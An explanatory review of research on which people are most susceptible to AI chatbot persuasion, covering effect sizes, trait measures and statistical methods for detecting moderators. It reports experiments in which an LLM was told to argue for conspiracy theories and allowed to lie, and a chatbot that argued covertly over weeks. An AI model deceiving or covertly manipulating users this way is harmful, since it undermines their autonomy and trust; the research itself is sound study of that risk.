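# Who is most easily persuaded by AI: the evidence on demographics, income, moral foundations and decision style

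## What susceptibility to AI persuasion means

Susceptibility to AI persuasion is how much talking with an AI system changes what a person thinks or does. These systems are mostly chatbots, and most chatbots since 2023 run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and can hold a conversation. Psychologists, political scientists and government researchers have run experiments in which a chatbot argues for a policy, a candidate or a charity, and measured how much people's views or behavior changed. On average, people are persuaded, but it is much less clear whether some kinds of people are more susceptible than others, such as older people compared with younger people, or people who go by gut feeling compared with people who deliberate. Knowing this could help regulators try to protect the most susceptible people first, but it could also help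 fraudsters target them.

### Persuasion, manipulation and susceptibility

Persuasion means changing someone's attitude, belief or action through communication. If a man tells his colleague that the train is twenty minutes faster than the car, and she takes the train as a result, he has persuaded her. Researchers who study chatbots usually narrow the term so that they can measure it. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, count only intentional attempts to move a person in a specified direction that produce a human outcome, such as a changed opinion or a purchase. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that most experiments narrow it further, to a shift in attitude over a single session, and leave out behaviour and lasting changes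 in belief.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, without giving them reasons they can inspect. If a man wants to stop his colleague from driving and invents a road closure, or sulks until she feels too guilty to drive, he has manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics such as guilt trips, peer pressure, emotional blackmail and gaslighting (making a person doubt her own judgment so that she relies on the manipulator's advice).

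Writers on AI disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion or something separate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as the harmful subset of persuasion that subverts a person's reasoning. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes the two and reserves "persuasion" for influence by reasons that the listener is free to reject. This is largely a difference in vocabulary, and under the broad definition above, manipulation counts as persuasion. Recognising manipulation in a real conversation is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the boundary between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence contentious.

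People are not reliable judges of AI's attempts to persuade them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM. The researchers told the LLM to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Belief shifted substantially in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the LLM as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it did.

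Susceptibility is how much a given persuasive attempt changes what a person thinks or does, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose two neighbours join a gym after talking to the same salesman, but the first had already decided to sign up that week and the second had no plan to. Only the second was susceptible to the pitch, although the gym's records show the same sale for both.

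People are therefore susceptible to particular attempts at persuasion and with respect to particular outcomes, not in general. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions and measured both what people thought of the petition and whether they signed it. The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across conditions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one study and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. An exploratory analysis comparing people rather than chatbots found that attitudes shifted mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. The group that was most easily persuaded therefore differed depending on whether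 persuasion meant changing people's attitudes or getting them to sign.

### The size of the average effect

Experimenters estimate a persuasive effect by randomly assigning people to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, which has a neutral conversation or none, and subtracting the control group's average outcome from the other group's. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with 76,977 UK adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

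Simon illustrates a ten-point change with a person who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

Newer models are somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured an effect of about 13.9 points compared with a neutral chat, larger than that of any group of human experts they recruited. Effects on what people do can be as large. In the petition experiments, a conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

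These numbers come from studies that paid people to have a conversation designed to persuade them, and most were measured a few minutes afterwards. The effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. In the 2026 comparison with experts, an effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9 five to ten months later. The effects also depend on the conversation being about the topic. Kalla and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that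 nobody has yet found laboratory-sized effects in the real world.

An average also doesn't show how much the effect varies between people. If a conversation moves opinion by ten points on average, everyone may have moved by ten, or one person in five may have moved by fifty and the rest not at all. Research on susceptible types of people assumes that the truth is closer to the second case, and that a questionnaire can identify in advance who will be persuaded.

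Much of the earlier research tested whether machines persuade better than people do, rather than who is most easily persuaded. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found the two about equally persuasive, though the "AI" in these experiments included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, restricted the comparison to LLMs. Their search ran to May 2025 and yielded 7 studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons.

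Each result is expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The pooled figure was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so LLMs and humans were about equally persuasive on average. Human persuaders do change minds, so this result does not mean that LLMs had no effect.

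The individual results differed considerably, and an estimated 76% of the variation (*I*²) reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the choice of AI model, the topic, or the use of a single message instead of a conversation explained these differences. None of the three made a significant difference alone. Together they seemed to account for 82% of the variation, but the statistical model fitted five coefficients to only 12 data points, and its estimates look doubtful. The estimated disadvantage of a single message rose from about 0.05 to 0.49, and the old GPT-3 models appeared more persuasive than GPT-4. The researchers warn of overfitting, which happens when a model has so many parameters that it fits the noise in the data.

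This variation is between studies, which differed in their chatbots, topics and outcome measures. Pooling the studies cannot show whether some participants within a study were easier to persuade than others, because that requires measuring the participants themselves.

### The traits and how researchers measure them

Demographic facts are the easiest to collect, and nearly every survey includes them. Researchers measure psychological traits with questionnaires. People rate how much they agree with a set of statements, and the researcher averages their answers about each trait into a score. The sample items below paraphrase typical questions, whose exact wording differs between versions.

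| Trait | What it covers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education | Position in the population | What is the highest qualification you hold? |
| Income | Usually household income, in bands | Which band contains your household's income last year, before tax? |
| Big Five personality traits | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, emotional stability | I see myself as dependable and self-disciplined (conscientiousness) |
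| Moral foundations | Concern with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | When you judge right and wrong, how relevant is it whether someone suffered? (care) |
| Decision style | Habit of deciding by reasoning (rational) or by feeling (intuitive) | I collect the facts before I decide (rational); I go with my gut (intuitive) |
| Need for cognition | How much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking | I would rather have a complex problem than a simple one |
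| Trust in AI | Confidence that AI systems are competent and honest | I can rely on what an AI system tells me |

Some of these scores are easy to misread. The decision style scale scores rational and intuitive habits separately, so a person can score high on both. Need for cognition measures how much a person enjoys hard thinking, and it can't replace a test of ability because someone may enjoy hard problems but be bad at them. The moral foundations questionnaire measures which concerns a person considers moral, and two people who score high on fairness may still want opposite tax policies. All the psychological scores rely on self-description, so a person who decides on impulse may sincerely report that she weighs the evidence.

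Unlike predictors such as age, trust in AI can easily change during a conversation with a chatbot. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, people who heard the chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory reported greater trust in AI than people who heard it argue against one. If researchers measure trust after the conversation, the score is therefore partly a result of the persuasion it is supposed to predict.

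### Weighing arguments or relying on cues

Two older theories suggest why traits like these might matter. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the first, the elaboration likelihood model, in the 1980s. They used "elaboration" to mean thinking about the arguments in a message. People who take the "central route" examine those arguments and change their minds if the arguments hold up. On the "peripheral route", they rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise or pleasantness. Which route a person takes depends on their motivation and ability to think about the arguments. A woman choosing her own pension, with a free evening, will check the figures. If she is reading about pension reform in a country she has never visited, she may just accept an economist's claims because of his profession.

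Chatbots supply material for both the central and peripheral routes. Of the eight rhetorical strategies in the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, filling the conversation with facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. This effect looks like central-route persuasion. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues counted the checkable claims in their own conversations and found that false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims. The researchers leave open the possibility that people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would make the quantity of facts a peripheral cue.

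The apparent source of a message is also a cue. Wardle and colleagues note that the same output may strike one user as expert knowledge and another as a corporate script, depending on what each imagines a chatbot to be. In transcripts of people arguing with a chatbot about conspiracy theories, they found that some participants dismissed it as a naive machine that believed whatever anyone had told it. Cues also connect this theory to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes how influence can bypass deliberate scrutiny, for example through emotional framing that sways judgment using peripheral cues.

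People with a high need for cognition should respond more to the quality of an argument, moving further than others for a good one and less for a bad one, rather than being harder to persuade overall. Suppose strong arguments move them by 12 points and everyone else by 8, while weak arguments move them by 2 and everyone else by 6. If a study used equal numbers of strong and weak arguments, both groups would move by 7 points on average. A researcher who pooled the results would report that need for cognition makes no difference, even though it affected responses to both kinds of argument.

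### Taking a message in and yielding to it

The second theory comes from William McGuire, an American social psychologist who worked on personality and persuasion in the 1960s. McGuire split persuasion into two steps. First a person has to receive the message, which means paying attention to it and understanding it. Then the person has to yield to it, that is, accept what it recommends. Failure at either step is enough to stop persuasion, so the chance of being persuaded is the product of the two:

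persuasion = reception × yielding

Some traits push the two steps, reception and yielding, in opposite directions. Education may be one, because it helps people both follow a complicated argument and find its flaws. Suppose such a trait, *t*, runs from 0 to 1, with reception equal to *t* and yielding equal to 1 − *t*. Persuasion is then *t*(1 − *t*).

| Trait *t* | Reception | Yielding | Persuasion |
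|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The most persuadable people are in the middle of the range, because people at the bottom miss the message and people at the top reject it. The slope of the curve is 1 − 2*t*, so the chance of persuasion peaks at *t* = 0.5, where it is 0.25, nearly three times the chance at 0.1 or 0.9. A researcher who fits a straight line to data from people spread evenly over the whole range will get a slope of exactly zero, and may wrongly conclude that the trait is irrelevant.

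A study can also mislead, even if it is correct about its own participants, when they all fall in one half of a trait's range. The trait will appear to protect people if everyone is in the upper half, as might happen with well-educated volunteers, and to make them vulnerable if everyone is in the lower half.

The trait's effect also depends on how difficult the message is. When a message is so simple that everyone takes it in, reception is 1 and persuasion is 1 − *t*, so persuasion falls linearly as the trait increases. With a difficult message, reception might rise only as *t*², which moves the peak up to *t* = 2/3. The same trait can therefore relate differently to persuasion in two sound experiments. This flexibility is also the theory's weakness, because some choice of curves will fit almost any result. To test the theory, a researcher has to measure reception and yielding separately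 or state in advance where the peak should be.

One study, which did not involve AI, suggests that the same trait can help a message at one step and hinder it at the next. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, asked 1,199 Americans for their opinion on two political issues, showed them a counterargument, and had them rate how reasonable it was before giving their opinion again. Conscientious people rated the counterargument as more reasonable than others did but changed their minds less. However, finding an argument reasonable is not quite what McGuire meant by reception, and the study lacked a control group that saw no argument.

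Chatbots may affect both steps. A chatbot can rephrase a point until the listener understands it, which should raise reception most among people who would otherwise have missed the message. If so, differences in yielding would decide who is persuaded, and people who are good at arguing back should have an advantage, provided they do argue back. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. These were light topics, and people may argue harder about issues such as immigration. But if skilled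 arguers also argue less with chatbots, differences in yielding would shrink too, and a trait that predicts who resists a human persuader could predict very little about who resists a chatbot.

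## How to test whether a trait predicts persuasion

The simplest way to look for susceptible people is to have many people talk to a chatbot, note who does what it asks, and check which traits those people share. This method finds people who are likely to comply, but it counts some people as persuaded who would have done the same thing without the chatbot.

### Predicting the outcome and predicting the effect

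Suppose researchers use a questionnaire to divide people into those who care a great deal about others' suffering and those who care less. They randomly assign half of each group to a chatbot that asks for a donation to charity and the other half to no chatbot. These are the shares who donate:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring people | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
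| Others | 20% | 40% | +20 points |

Caring people were already more generous without the chatbot, and talking to it raised their donation rate only half as much as it raised other people's. A researcher who saw only the people who talked to the chatbot would find that 60% of caring people donated, compared with 40% of the others, and might wrongly conclude that chatbots persuade caring people most easily.

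A baseline predictor is a trait that correlates with the outcome whether or not anyone tries to persuade, while a moderator is a trait that correlates with the size of the persuasive effect. In this example caring is both, because caring people donate more but the chatbot has less effect on them. If the chatbot had raised donations by 15 points in both groups, caring would still predict who donates, but it wouldn't help identify who is more easily persuaded.

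A trait can predict what people will do without predicting how much a message will change it. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed an experiment with over 53,000 students at New York community colleges, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their application for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who renewed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. If a college could remind only some students, choosing those least likely to renew on their own would be a very poor approach, because the reminders did little for them. Students with a middling chance of renewing responded best, and the researchers estimate that reminding a well-chosen half would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

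### The effect for people with a given trait

Statisticians write Y(1) for what a person would do after talking to the chatbot and Y(0) for what the same person would do without it. The chatbot's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). The average effect among people with trait *x* is then

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where E means the average and the part after the bar restricts it to people whose trait X has the value *x*. In the donation example, τ is 10 points for caring people and 20 for the others. A trait is a moderator if τ(x) changes with *x*.

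Each person either talks to the chatbot or doesn't, so we can't observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. Random assignment lets us estimate the average effect for a group, though not each person's effect. Among people with the same trait, those assigned to the chatbot and those not assigned to it differ beforehand only by chance, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates τ(x).

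Researchers usually estimate all of this at once with a regression:

Y = a + bT + cX + d(T×X)

Here T is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot and 0 for everyone else, and X is 1 for caring people and 0 for the others. In percentage points, the donation example gives these values:

- a = 20, the share of the others who donate without the chatbot
- b = 20, the chatbot's effect on the others
- c = 30, how much more often caring people donate without the chatbot
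- d = −10, the chatbot's effect on caring people minus its effect on the others

Only d, the interaction, measures whether caring people are more or less susceptible. A regression without the last term estimates a single effect of the chatbot for everyone, so it can't show whether a trait changes that effect, no matter how many traits it includes.

If everyone in a study talks to the chatbot, T is always 1 and the estimated coefficient on caring is c + d, which is +20 here. The estimate is positive even though d is negative, and the researcher can't separate c from d. Randomly assigning people to different chatbots doesn't fix this. *Talk2AI* (2026), which randomly assigned 770 Italian adults to talk to one of four LLMs, can show whether a trait changes the difference between LLMs, but not whether it changes the effect of talking to an LLM compared with not talking to one.

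In their second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the regression with an interaction, using people's earlier support for the petition as X, and found that the people whose attitudes shifted were mostly not the ones the chatbot got to sign. A further check suggested that a lack of room left on the scale was not the only reason existing supporters' attitudes didn't shift.

Whether a trait is a moderator can also depend on the units used to measure the effect. Suppose a chatbot multiplies everyone's odds of donating by 1.5. Someone with a 50% chance of donating goes to 60%, a gain of 10 points, while someone with a 10% chance goes to about 14%, a gain of 4. The first person is more susceptible in percentage points, but the two are equally susceptible by odds ratio (the odds with the chatbot divided by the odds without it). Both descriptions are correct, but percentage points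 are more useful to a charity or a regulator because they show how many extra people donate. In the financial aid experiment, a simple model that assumed one odds ratio for all students targeted reminders better than a flexible machine-learning model that estimated the effects directly.

### A moderator need not be a cause

Researchers can randomly assign the chatbot but not a person's age or personality. Even a trait that really does predict how much the chatbot persuades people may therefore only be a proxy for something else.

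Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of daily chatbot users by 5 points and everyone else's by 15, and age makes no difference within either group. If 80% of young people and 20% of old people are daily users, the average effect is 7 points for the young and 13 for the old. A study would correctly report that older people are more susceptible, but the difference would come entirely from how many of them use chatbots daily.

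Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, reserves the term "causal moderation" for cases where changing the trait would change the treatment's effect. He shows that the conventional estimate of an interaction doesn't reliably measure this, and sets out the assumptions under which researchers can estimate it, including adjustment for other traits that might be responsible. Whether the distinction matters depends on the purpose. A bank deciding which customers to warn about AI scams can use age if it predicts susceptibility, whatever the reason. To make those customers less susceptible, the bank needs to know whether the cause is something it can change, such as unfamiliarity with chatbots.

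Causes are even harder to identify when researchers measure the supposed trait after the conversation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, then asked them whether they thought their opponent was a person or an AI. People who thought they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have inferred from well-written arguments that their opponent was a machine. The researchers do not choose between these explanations.

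### Why moderators are hard to find

Experiments need far more people to show that an effect differs between groups than to show that it exists. The statistician Andrew Gelman derives the number in the title of *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) as follows.

Take an experiment with N people, half of whom talk to the chatbot, and let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome within each group. The average of *n* people has variance σ²/*n*. The average effect is the difference between two groups of N/2 people, so its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

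√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now divide the people equally by some trait. The interaction is the effect in one half minus the effect in the other, so it involves four groups of N/4 people, and its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. If it is also half as large, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

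Suppose a chatbot moves opinion by 10 points on average, 12.5 in one group and 7.5 in the other, and that opinions have a standard deviation of 25. Researchers usually want 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, which requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Detecting the average effect with that power takes about 200 people, while detecting the 5-point difference between the groups takes about 3,100.

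With 200 people, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about 10%. An estimate would have to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant, and the significant estimates would average about 17 points, more than three times the true difference. Small studies that find a moderator will therefore usually exaggerate it greatly.

The factor of 16 depends on the interaction being half the size of the average effect, and some readers of Gelman's post saw no particular reason to expect that. He defends it as a reasonable default for treatments that work fairly consistently. In a second post under the same title, Gelman (2023) works through cases where the effect varies more:

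| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

The factor in the donation example is 9, which falls between the first two cases. Detecting that the chatbot works on average would take about 310 people, and detecting that it works better on the less caring would take about 2,800. If a trait perfectly separated people whom chatbots persuade from those they never persuade, even modest experiments should have detected it. Finding nothing in a study of a few hundred people is good evidence against such a trait, but weak evidence against one that raises or lowers the effect by a third.

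These calculations assume that half the people have the trait and that the questionnaire classifies everyone correctly. If only one person in ten has the trait, the study needs 2.8 times as many people. If the questionnaire instead misclassifies 20% of each group, a true difference of 10 points appears as 6, and detecting it also takes 2.8 times as many people.

Low power also makes studies appear to disagree when they don't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared scores on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion with how far people were persuaded in three experiments. The estimated relationship was positive and similar in size in all three, but reliably different from zero in only one. Counting significant results would give one success and two failures, yet the estimate from all three combined was reliably different from zero.

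A related mistake is to test each group separately and compare which effects are significant. Suppose a chatbot moves women by 10 points and men by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The effect on women is significant and the effect on men isn't. But the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which could easily be chance, so these results don't show that the chatbot persuades only women. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this error among the reasons so many small studies appear to have found interactions.

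### Testing many traits

Surveys make it cheap to measure many traits, and each one gives the researcher another chance to be fooled. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if data at least that extreme would turn up no more than 5% of the time when the trait makes no difference. A useless trait therefore has a 95% chance of correctly looking useless. If a study tests 23 unrelated traits, none of which matters, the chance of at least one false finding is

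1 − 0.95²³ = 0.69

or 69%. Testing the same traits against three unrelated outcomes makes 69 tests and raises the chance to 97%. Real traits overlap, which usually lowers these figures somewhat, but the problem remains.

False findings can outnumber true ones. Suppose 3 of the 23 traits moderate persuasion and the study has 10% power to detect each. At a 5% significance threshold, it would produce an average of 0.3 true findings from those 3 traits and 1 false finding from the other 20, so about three in four of its significant findings would be false.

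The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 23 traits, a result counts only if its *p*-value, the probability of data at least that extreme when the trait makes no difference, is below 0.0022. This keeps the chance of any false finding to about 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly more lenient. It applies this threshold only to the smallest *p*-value, divides 5% by 22 for the next smallest, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*th with 0.05 × *k* divided by the number of tests, and counts every result up to the last one that passes.

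Suppose a study of six traits produces *p*-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Without correction, the first three traits are significant at the 0.05 level. Only the first remains significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction, while the first two remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't make up for a sample that is too small. If a study has 10% power to detect a moderator at the usual significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for 23 tests reduces that to about 1%. The study will rarely report a false moderator, but it will also miss almost every true one.

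Corrections also work only if researchers count all the tests they ran, including the ones they abandoned. A researcher who finds no effect of age might split people at 40, then at 60, then look only at women. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Before seeing the data, researchers publish a dated plan of which traits they will test, on which outcome, with how many people and by which analysis. Readers can then tell planned tests from those added later.

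Gelman warns that researchers who preregister only the main effect can still turn to interactions if it fails to appear. One of his examples is a claim that men's arm size affects their political attitudes, which depended on taking their parents' socioeconomic status into account. A stricter approach is to explore one set of data and test the resulting ideas on another. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* when they preregistered six possible moderators of LLM persuasion.

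### Choosing what to measure

Most experiments ask about an attitude before and after the conversation. This makes the estimate more precise because researchers can account for differences between people that existed at the start. But they also need a comparison group, because the change from before to after combines the effect of the persuader's arguments with the effect of taking part. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people in most conditions ended up further from their opponent's position than they had started, perhaps because arguing for an assigned side had hardened their views.

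People with different traits also often hold different opinions before anyone tries to persuade them, which makes it harder to compare how much they change. Suppose caring people rate a charity at 60 on average and others rate it at 30, and nobody tries to persuade either group. When researchers ask again, neither average has changed, but individual answers have moved halfway back towards their own group's average. Subtracting the first answer from the second shows no average change in either group. Another common method, analysis of covariance, compares people who gave the same first answer. Among those who first said 45, the caring people now average 52.5 and the others 37.5, so this method shows a 15-point difference between the groups even though nobody was persuaded.

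A control group solves this problem because the same 15 points appear there and cancel out when the two groups are compared. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with LLMs shift people's values, reports both analyses and treats their agreement as informative because they disagree whenever starting points are unbalanced.

Asking people whether the chatbot changed their mind is quicker, but the answers can be badly wrong. In 2017 a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% answered "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021) argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* that many people use such questions to express how much they support someone rather than how much their support has changed.

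Graham and Coppock tested this with a similar accusation against Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Graham and Coppock then randomly assigned other people to read about Cornish with or without the accusation. It lowered Republicans' support by 2 points on a seven-point scale and barely changed Democrats' support, probably because few of them would have voted for him anyway. Anyone relying on the self-reports would have wrongly concluded that the accusation mainly affected Democrats.

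In 12 of 20 comparisons, the opinion change people reported was in the opposite direction from the effect found in the experiment. When people were instead asked for their current opinion, and then for what they would have thought without the information, the number fell to 3.

Measuring behaviour avoids some of these problems, because signing a petition takes effort and donating means giving up money. In the petition experiments, the researchers counted a signature only if the person opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and pressed a button. But results can differ between behaviours even within one study. The chatbot made people 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep their donation with the organisation behind the petition instead of switching to another charity. It also led them to click a button 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, to raise money for the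 organisation, but this effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out one petition about child poverty. A trait that moderates the chatbot's effect on one behaviour may therefore not moderate its effect on another, and researchers who measure several behaviours have to count each as a further test.

### Variance explained

Studies of traits often report R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression accounts for:

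R² = 1 − (variation left over ÷ total variation)

R² measures how well the traits in a regression predict the outcome. An R² of 0 means that the regression predicts no better than the overall average, and an R² of 1 means that it predicts everyone's outcome perfectly. A high R² does not necessarily mean that the traits identify who is persuadable.

With equal numbers of people in all four groups, the variation in the donation example divides up like this:

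| Part of the regression | Size | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Caring (baseline difference, averaged over both conditions) | 25 points | 6.4% |
| Chatbot (average effect) | 15 points | 2.3% |
| Interaction (difference in susceptibility) | 10 points | 0.3% |

The chatbot doubled donations among less caring people but explains only 2.3% of the variation in decisions. Most of that variation has nothing to do with the chatbot or with caring. The interaction between the two adds only 0.3%, although it is the only part that shows who is more susceptible. Gelman notes that an important predictor can leave R² almost unchanged when individual outcomes vary as much as they do in psychology.

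R² also depends on what share of people get the chatbot, even if its effect on each person stays the same. If the researchers had assigned the chatbot to 5% of people instead of half, it would explain about 0.5% of the variation. If they had assigned it to everyone, it would explain none.

Adding more traits raises R² even when they are meaningless, because of overfitting. With 200 people and 23 random traits, R² would average about 12%, more than the 9% that caring, the chatbot and the interaction explain together.

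## The donation experiments that first asked who is persuaded

Researchers based mainly at the University of California, Davis, published two linked studies, in 2019 and 2020, in which people were asked to give part of their pay to a charity. The researchers then looked for traits the donors shared. In the 2019 study other people made the request in conversation, and in the 2020 study a chatbot built from those conversations made it. Both studies predate the wide use of conversational LLMs, and the chatbot was far cruder than those in later experiments.

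### People persuading people

Wang, Shi and colleagues wanted to build a chatbot that adapts its appeals to each person, so for *Persuasion for Good* (2019) they gathered examples of persuasion to learn from. They recruited 1,285 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and collected 1,017 typed conversations between pairs of them. Many people took part more than once.

Everyone first answered 62 questions, which gave scores on 23 traits: the Big Five, six moral foundations (the usual five plus freedom), ten personal values and the two decision styles. The researchers then randomly chose one member of each pair as the persuader, who had to get the other person, the persuadee, to give some of their pay to Save the Children. The persuader received tips on how to do this, while the persuadee knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten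 turns, both privately typed in how much they wanted to give. The sums were small. In one conversation that Wang and colleagues print, the persuader got the persuadee to pledge all of the $0.30 available by promising to give the same amount.

In the end 54% of persuadees gave something. So did 42% of persuaders.

To find out which persuadees gave, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how each trait goes with the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Its coefficients, written β, are on a logarithmic scale, and raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power β turns them into odds ratios. Five traits were significant:

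| Trait | β | Odds ratio | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.58 | 1.8 | below 0.001 |
| Care (moral foundation) | 0.38 | 1.5 | below 0.001 |
| Rational decision style | 0.25 | 1.3 | below 0.05 |
| Benevolence (personal value) | 0.18 | 1.2 | below 0.05 |
| Age | 0.02 | 1.02 | below 0.05 |

Each odds ratio shows how the odds of donating change with one more unit of the trait. The ratio for age is close to 1 because the unit is a single year; a thirty-year difference in age multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Income (β = −0.01) and being male rather than female (β = −0.11) made no detectable difference. Wang and colleagues write that intuitive people gave less often, but that coefficient was −0.02 and not significant.

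It is unclear how many people these figures describe. The researchers report a sample of 252 different persuadees, but in a note on the trait results they report it as all 1,017 conversations, which may count some people more than once.

The regression results cover 37 coefficients, so about two would be significant by chance even if no trait mattered. Agreeableness and care remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, because their *p*-values are below 0.05/37, or about 0.0014. Age, benevolence and rational style have *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and would lose significance under any of the usual corrections.

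Wang and colleagues suggest that older people gave more often because they have more money or have children of their own. Their null result for income counts against the money explanation. Older people may also enjoy giving more. Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues (2016), in *Greater Emotional Gain from Giving in Older Adults*, found that older adults got more positive feeling than younger ones from both planning a donation and having made it. If that explains the result, age would predict donations even if no one tried to persuade people to give.

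### Which strategies worked on whom

The traits above describe who gave, regardless of what the persuader said. Wang and colleagues also asked whether particular strategies worked better on particular people, which is closer to asking who is susceptible. Four research assistants labelled every sentence in 300 of the conversations, using ten strategies. Seven were appeals, such as logical arguments, emotional stories, facts about the charity's credibility, or "foot-in-the-door" (starting with a tiny request). The other three were types of question, such as whether the persuadee had heard of the charity or had children.

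Averaged over all participants, explaining how the donation worked was the only strategy associated with more giving. The researchers point out that the causation may be reversed, since people who already intend to give are likely to ask how.

Some strategies seemed to suit some people better than others:

- Emotional appeals went with more giving among extraverts (β = 0.54).
- Personal questions went with more giving among neurotic people (0.76) and less among people who valued authority (−0.97).
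- Asking whether they knew the charity went with less giving among agreeable people (−1.34).
- Foot-in-the-door went with more giving among intuitive people (0.47).

These are probably a mixture of real patterns and noise. Ten strategies crossed with the Big Five, six moral foundations and two decision styles make 130 interactions, and chance alone would produce six or seven significant ones. At least 11 were significant, but the results don't show which are real. The sample of 252 people was also small for finding interactions.

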